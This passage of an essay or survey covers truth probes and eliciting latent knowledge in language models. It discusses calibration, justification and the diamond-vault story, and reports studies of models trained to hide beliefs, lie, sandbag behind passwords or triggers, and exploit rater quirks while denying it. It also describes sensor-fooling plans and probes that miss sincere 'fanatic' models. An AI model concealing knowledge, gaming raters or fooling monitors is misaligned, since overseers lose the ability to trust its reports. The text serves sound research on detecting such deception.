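The expected calibration error measures this kind of mismatch. To compute it, researchers group claims by the probability the probe gave them, then average the gaps between each group's mean probability and the share of its claims that are true. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 40 are true. Both gaps are 0.1, so the error is 0.1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A probe that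 always gives 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

Bao and colleagues tested how useful a probe's probabilities are in practice. They trained a linear probe on plain factual statements, had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each, and kept the answers to which the probe assigned a probability above 0.5. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct.

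These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was quite informative. An acceptance was much less informative. Out of 1,000 answers, about 447 would be wrong, and the probe would accept about 288 of these. More than a third of the accepted answers would be wrong.

It is also unclear whose confidence a probe's output measures. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and forecasting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice and may be very accurate, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that an output of 0.5 might mean the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't read the model's state.

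A model's signals of confidence can predict different things. *Not One Belief* describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The calibrated probabilities that the models gave to the words of their answers did track correctness. So a probe trained to predict stated confidence might mostly reveal what a model will do.

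A probe can also be calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. In the example of the 100 office-holders, five of whom had been replaced, a probe that gave every claim a score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated.

### The lottery ticket

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. A ticket holder who knows the odds believes that her ticket lost. Her belief has a 99.9999% chance of being true. She also believes that her football team won last night, because she read the score in a newspaper that misprints one score in 10,000. This second belief is a hundred times more likely to be false. Yet many philosophers think she is justified in believing that her team won, but not that her ticket lost. Her belief about the ticket rests only on the odds, and nothing connects it to what happened in the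 draw.

Another argument involves combining beliefs. If she is justified in believing that her ticket lost, she is equally justified in believing this of every other ticket. If she may combine justified beliefs, she is justified in believing that all million tickets lost, which she knows is false. Some philosophers deny that people may always combine justified beliefs. Others say that she is justified in being 99.9999% confident that her ticket lost, but not in simply believing it.

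Language models are often asked questions that they can answer from base rates alone. Suppose a user asks whether a little-known chemist won a Nobel Prize. A model that has read nothing about the chemist can say no and will almost certainly be right, since hardly any chemists win one. A well-calibrated probe might give this answer a 0.999 probability of being right, and give only 0.97 to a date the model learned from several good records. Any cut-off that accepts the date also accepts the answer about the chemist. So if only the date is justified, no cut-off on the probability of being right can test for justification, however well calibrated the probe is.

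A probe could still tell the two answers apart by other features of the model's states, such as whether the answer drew on anything stored about the chemist. Some theories of justification don't require the probe to distinguish them. A process reliabilist could say that the belief about the ticket is justified because going by the odds is extremely reliable in a large lottery. The probability may be all that matters to a librarian who only wants few wrong answers, but it matters less to someone who needs to know whether the model has information about this particular chemist.

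### Validity and plausibility

Logical arguments let researchers vary support and truth separately. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used 1,280 short arguments, both valid and invalid, with conclusions that were true or false in the real world. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false.

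Models often confused an argument's validity with the truth of its conclusion. When asked to judge validity without reasoning first, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. It correctly classified 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions and 68% of those with true conclusions.

The researchers then computed one direction from the arguments that a model judged valid or invalid, and another from single statements that it judged true or false. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine between these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction had a cosine close to zero or slightly negative with the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements, one of them about whether a request was harmful. Pushing activations along the truth direction also changed verdicts about validity,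 and pushing them along the validity direction changed verdicts about truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the two directions are related because valid arguments in the training text mostly have true premises.

A truth probe might therefore respond to support partly because the model itself confuses support with truth. But the directions come from the models' verdicts rather than the correct answers, so they show how the models judge, not everything their states contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". Yet a probe of its states separated the conclusions that followed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.964, on forms of argument the probe hadn't been trained on. The AUROC was still 0.897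 when the wrong conclusion used the same words as the right one. A model's states can thus contain information about whether premises support a conclusion even when its answers don't reflect it.

Validity and justification are different, though. A valid argument from absurd premises gives no reason to believe its conclusion, and the harbour records support the date 1871 even though they don't prove it.

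### An experiment that would separate the candidates

A brief search found no study that labels claims by how well justified they are while holding their truth fixed. Such a study could start with obscure facts that researchers can check but the model hasn't learned, such as the dates when small lighthouses were first lit. Each prompt would contain a claim and a short account of where it came from.

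| | Good grounds | Bad grounds |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | A well-kept harbour record gives the right year | A fortune-teller names the right year by luck |
| False claim | A well-kept harbour record contains a rare copying error | A fortune-teller names the wrong year |

The main theories of justification largely agree on these cases. An evidentialist would say that the record supports the claim, and a reliabilist would say that relying on such records usually leads to true beliefs. Cases involving forgers and clairvoyants, on which the theories disagree, could be left for later.

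The most informative comparison is between the fortune-teller's lucky true claim and the record's false one. A truth probe should rank the fortune-teller's claim higher, while a probe for good grounds should rank the record's claim higher. If the facts are obscure, however, nothing in the model's states would reveal which records contain errors, so no probe could find them. The researchers would need a second set of claims, about facts the model learned in training. The model would then have grounds from its training as well as from the prompt, and the labels would describe only those in the prompt. If an existing truth probe ranked claims from records higher in the first set but ranked claims regardless of source in the second, it would probably be tracking the model's overall opinion of whether a claim is true.

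The researchers could separate grounds from confidence by pairing each well-grounded claim with a badly grounded one that the model considers equally probable. There should be enough such pairs, since Kim and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was nearly as confident after faulty arithmetic as after sound arithmetic. The researchers could also mention the year equally often in both prompts, which would help control for the likelihood of the wording.

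The probe would also have to work on new topics and new kinds of grounds. If it had been trained only on claims based on records or fortune-tellers, it might just have learned to detect the word "record". Researchers could train it on claims about lighthouses, test it on sums with sound or faulty working, and compare it with a classifier given only the text. Lottery-style claims, such as "this ticket will lose", would make a good final test. A probe for confidence should rank them near the top, but a probe for good grounds should not if many philosophers are right that long odds alone don't justify believing a ticket will lose.

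## What follows for eliciting latent knowledge

Truth probes seem to track a model's opinion of a claim better than its grounds for that opinion. How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. One use is finding out what a model has worked out but doesn't report, which AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with a story about an AI that guards a diamond.

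### Two ways to report on a diamond

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that only the AI can operate well. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

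But to predict that video, the predictor presumably had to work out that the picture would be there. Developers could therefore add a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" from the predictor's internal states. They would train it on simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't.

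Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. They agree in every simple scenario, but when the video hides a theft, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people label 1,000 scenarios and get 20 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a translator that is always right matches only 980, so training would favour the simulator.

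A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and its labels also come from people. A linear probe couldn't simulate human reasoning by itself. But a model trained on a great deal of human writing may already represent what people would conclude, and the probe could learn to read that instead of what the model believes.

Christiano and colleagues considered favouring simple reporters because a simulator, unlike a translator, needs a whole model of human reasoning. But translation can be complicated too. If the predictor only represents what is at each point in space, a translator has to search all those points to tell whether the diamond is in the vault. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

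*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers making the reporter rely on early steps of the computation, before the predictor has worked out the video. This can fail if a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place, and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Early in the computation, the predictor may not have computed whether the theft happens, but it can already have computed that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that has learned to answer "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would miss the theft. Probing an early layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe reads the facts rather than what people will think of them.

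*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach: training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model still has to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it was trained with.

### What "knows" means in the story

Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and don't define it formally. They thought researchers could manage without a definition for the time being, because every method they had considered failed even when the model clearly knew the right answer.

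They do list some signs that a model knows its answer is worse than another. The question should be about a definite fact in the world, and the two answers should be very different. Some feature of the model's computation should be robustly correlated with that fact, and this correlation should help explain why the model performs well. The model's outputs should also do better in the actual world, where the other answer is right, than they would if its own answer were right.

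None of these signs involves reasons the model could give or become aware of. The list is closer to externalism, because whether a feature is robustly correlated with a fact depends on the model's surroundings. The list also requires the better answer to be true. A model fooled by the same trick as the people watching doesn't know whether the diamond is safe or gone.

The standard for the reporter is less demanding. The reporter fails only if it gives an answer that the model clearly knows is worse than another, so it can repeat the model's mistakes without failing. Christiano and colleagues accept that some tricks will fool the model too, and that a direct translator will then answer wrongly.

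### Three targets and four cases

Developers could ask for more than this. A belief reporter would state whatever the model believes. A justified-belief reporter would state a belief only if it was justified, and a knowledge reporter would do so only if the model knew it. Otherwise, these two would give no answer. Four cases show how the three reporters differ:

- Concealment: several working sensors enable the model to work out that a thief has taken the diamond, but it tells people that the diamond is safe.
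- A shared false feed: a thief takes the diamond and plays an old recording into the camera cable. The model and the people watching receive the same pictures and believe the diamond is safe.
- A lucky guess: the diamond is gone, and the model believes this only because the lights flickered, which had nothing to do with the theft.
- Good reasoning from bad data: the diamond is safe, but the scale under it, which had worked for years, broke this morning and reads zero. The model concludes that the diamond is gone.

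| Case | Where the diamond is | Belief reporter | Justified-belief reporter | Knowledge reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Shared false feed | Gone | "Safe" | "Safe" on most internalist views; on reliabilist ones, it depends how often such feeds are genuine | No answer |
| Lucky guess | Gone | "Gone" | No answer | No answer |
| Bad data | Safe | "Gone" | "Gone" on most views | No answer |

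All three reporters reveal the concealed theft, but only the knowledge reporter never gives a false answer. Requiring justification makes a clear difference only in the case of the lucky guess, where it causes people to miss a true warning. That may be acceptable, since a model that infers theft whenever the lights flicker will usually be wrong.

The knowledge reporter does best, but nobody could build one from internal states alone, because a model is in the same internal state whether it receives a live picture or a perfect recording. Whether a probe could detect justified belief depends on which view of justification is used.

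| Target | View of justification | Could internal states settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Any | Yes, if beliefs are internal states that researchers can identify |
| Justified belief | Mentalism | Yes in principle, though testing what a belief rests on may require interventions |
| Justified belief | Accessibilism | Yes in principle, if researchers can also find out what the model could become aware of |
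| Justified belief | Process reliabilism | Only the type of process, not how often it succeeds |
| Justified belief | Proper function | No, because it also depends on the conditions in which training shaped the model |
| Justified belief | Knowledge first | No, because only knowledge counts as justified |
| Knowledge | Any | No, except for truths such as those of mathematics, which don't depend on the surroundings |

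### Whether belief is enough

The case for settling for belief is that it would address the original worry that AI systems might understand critical facts and not report them. On the traditional account, anyone who knows something also believes it, so a perfect belief reporter would reveal everything the model knows, along with its mistakes and lucky guesses. Belief is also the best candidate for something that lies wholly inside the model.

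Concealment may also be less likely than error to go away as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty by comparing what models said with what they believed, and accuracy by comparing what they believed with the truth. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

However, the diamond's owner wants to know where the diamond is, and an honest report from a misled model can lead to its loss just as a lie can. The model's search for good plans increases this risk. Suppose it considers 100,000 plans, of which ten would keep the diamond safe. It recognises all ten, but also wrongly believes that one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 100 plans, would work. A belief reporter would then approve about 110 plans, and about 100 of them would lose the diamond. The model judges about 99.9% of all the plans correctly, but only about 9% of the approved plans would work.

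A model's sincere errors can also be more serious than a mistake about a diamond. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes which look for a conflict between a model's true and stated goals fail on models that believe their harmful behaviour is virtuous. Such a model has no reason to hide its goals, so the probe has no conflict to detect.

These are good reasons not to act on a model's beliefs without further checks, but they don't show that developers should aim for justified belief instead. On most internalist views, the model with the false feed is justified, so a reporter of justified beliefs would also answer "safe". Reliabilists have to choose which plans to count. The model's judgement is extremely reliable over all 100,000 plans, which would make its 100 mistaken approvals justified. But it is very unreliable over the plans it approved,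 which would make none of its approvals justified, including the ten correct ones. Only the second measure would protect the diamond, and people would have to check how the approved plans turned out to calculate it.

Belief therefore seems the right target for getting a model to reveal what it has worked out. Deciding whether to act on the answer requires further information, most of which lies outside the model.

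### Asking people to label justification

A justified-belief reporter would also be harder to train. Suppose the model infers that the diamond is gone from slight voltage changes across thousands of transistors in the camera. This might be excellent evidence, but the people labelling the examples wouldn't recognise it and would probably label the belief unjustified. They might also label a belief justified because the model gave a fluent explanation, even if that explanation had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. A reporter would match these labels best by predicting what people find convincing, which would make it a human simulator again.

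Someone can sometimes open the vault, check whether the diamond is there, and correct a wrong label. Each correction counts against the simulator. But opening the vault doesn't reveal whether a belief was justified, since a justified belief can be false and a lucky guess can be true. Researchers could label beliefs by how often similar ones turn out true, but they would first have to decide which beliefs count as similar.

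Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. "Is this belief justified?" isn't such a question, because philosophers can agree on every detail of what happened to Norman the clairvoyant and still disagree about whether his belief was justified.

Developers could instead train a reporter on narrower questions about grounds, such as which sensors an answer depended on, or whether the model would have answered differently if the scale had shown the usual weight. Researchers can check these answers by changing the reading and running the model again, without judging whether the reasons were good. Because the labels come from these experiments, a reporter that only predicts human opinion will get some of them wrong.

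### Does the test model believe what it hides?

To test whether a method can reveal hidden beliefs, researchers need models that are hiding something. They usually tell a model to lie or train it to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might give the answer as a reflex. Showing that the model has the hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can detect in some other way.

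They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained, and in most of them found only limited evidence of the supposed hidden beliefs. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the usual starting points for such training, also gave unreliable answers about itself. Before any of this training, it answered falsely that it had things like hidden goals on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, each of which discussed a secret in its written reasoning but denied it in its answers. Some of these models had learned the user's gender and used it when giving advice, but denied knowing it when asked. To check that the models had not just learned to state the belief in their reasoning, the researchers also gave them tasks that drew on the belief without mentioning it. They measured detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success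 rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy on the trained models |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |
| A new probe, applied after asking the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| An existing deception probe | 0.52 |
| A classifier that uses the model's answer probabilities on unrelated follow-up questions | 0.50 |

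The last three detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the researchers told the original models to lie. The method that reads the models' reasoning had an advantage, because the researchers chose models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The new probe still worked when they used instructions to give a model the gender secret, and failed only when they used training. Training a model to lie therefore seems to change the signal this probe relies on.

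In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with language models they trained to detect lies. On new kinds of lies, the trained models barely did better than models that were only given instructions.

The hidden knowledge in test models can also be too easy to extract. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that success on such models is weak evidence that a method would work on more capable ones. Basani, Tan and Li add in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that methods which retrain a model to be honest may erase the deceptive behaviour they are supposed to uncover.

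### Telling hidden answers from missing ones

Police sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible false ones and look for a stronger bodily response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to multiple-choice questions. Dingeto took questions that a model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie, and computed the average difference between the model's activations at the right option and at the wrong ones. On a new question, the test counts the option whose activations are furthest in the direction of this difference as the one the model recognises.

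When Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers, the method picked out the right option between 70% and 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer even when honest, it did so only 28% to 40% of the time (chance is 25%). We would expect this if the method reads a model's belief and has no separate access to the truth. If someone had misled a model about a question, the method would presumably pick the false option the model believed.

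The method also distinguished answers a model was hiding from answers it had lost. Dingeto trained Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the method still found 85% of the answers the model hid. After a different kind of training, meant to remove dangerous knowledge, the rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer.

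Adding the recognition direction to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So this signal can affect which answer the model chooses, although the choice may not always depend on it. The method failed on a model that Dingeto trained to hide its recognition as well as its answers, doing no better than it does on questions a model can't answer.

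### When a probe beats the model's answer

A probe that finds information missing from a model's answer isn't necessarily better than a closer look at the model's outputs. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, answered "yes" to every question about logical conclusions. The probe of its states had an AUROC of 0.964, but *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also reports an AUROC of 0.887 for the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The score for "yes" was always higher, but its lead tended to be larger for good conclusions than for bad ones. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

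In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over these scores shrank from 0.076 to 0.008, so most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. When models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten surface features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818).

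A small model with a bias towards "yes" isn't hiding anything, though. Dingeto compared probes with outputs on models that were hiding answers, testing how well each method could tell a hidden answer from one the model didn't have. On the Gemma model that needed a trigger, the recognition method had an AUROC of 0.718, and a detector that used only outputs had 0.645. On a model that answered properly only when given a password, the recognition method scored 0.89 and the output detector 0.85, and combining them gave 0.93. That model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, which made them easy to detect from its outputs. When a model gives wrong answers confidently, they look like honest ones, and the output detector falls towards chance while the detector that uses internal states still works.

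Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models without altering them for the experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid some political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them, but the models sometimes answer correctly. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such topics and compared their replies with over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

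Over ten replies to each question, one of the two models gave 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it to be honest on unrelated topics, it gave 73%. That training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have been in the model already. No method eliminated all the false statements.

Showing the model its own reply as if another model had written it, and asking whether it was accurate, detected false replies surprisingly well. This method did almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes did worse on the larger Qwen3 model and about equally well on the smaller one, but they took much less compute to run.

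In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word, and had another AI guess it. Clues from the models' internal states helped it guess, but here too the best text-only methods helped more.

### A reporter that outdid its labels

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, built something close to the reporter in the diamond story. They trained a small set of extra weights, switched on after a model has answered, so that the model reviews its answer honestly. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit quirks in how raters scored answers and to deny doing so. The quirks were invented, and one was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries.

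The model itself never reported this behaviour, but with the extra weights on, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama that had never learned about the quirks read the same answers and flagged only 46.1% of those that exploited one.

Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training reviews, and none of them mentioned the quirks. A reporter that only imitated its labeller could not have identified the quirks. This is fairly strong evidence that training on easy cases can produce a reporter that reveals more than its labeller could.

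This is weaker evidence that the reporter can tell why the model gave a particular answer. The reviewing model has the same stored information about the quirks, so it could identify them from the text, as an informed reader could. Researchers could test this by showing it similar answers written by a person. If it still reported mentioning a country's population to please the raters, it would be inferring a motive from the text.

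### What to read inside and what to check outside

In the vault, people could use methods that read internal states to learn what the model believes and what the belief depends on. They would still have to check for themselves whether the scale works, whether the pictures are live, and how often the plans that the model approves succeed. What they learn from inside the model can show them where to look.

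Suppose the vault has 40 sensors, and testing them all takes a week. The model believes the diamond is gone, and when researchers change the readings one at a time, only the scale's reading affects that belief. An engineer can put a known weight on the scale and find the fault in a few minutes. If the belief depends on the flickering lights instead, people can discount it straight away. If the model believes the diamond is safe and that belief depends on a single camera cable, a guard can go and look.

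People could measure the model's reliability by checking a random sample of its reports. If 5% of its reports are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one false report about 95% of the time. The sample should come from the plans that the model approved, because its success rate over all plans can be far higher than over the approved ones. For plans that could do irreversible harm, people would have to check the model's predictions in a simulation or on a smaller scale, where the model may behave differently.

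Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more sensors, because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool all of them. A belief reporter helps most in this situation. If the model has worked out that a plan will fool the guard as well as the camera, the reporter can reveal this before anyone carries out the plan. If the model is mistaken too, only an outside check that doesn't depend on the same source can help, which rules out a guard who watches the camera feed from another room.
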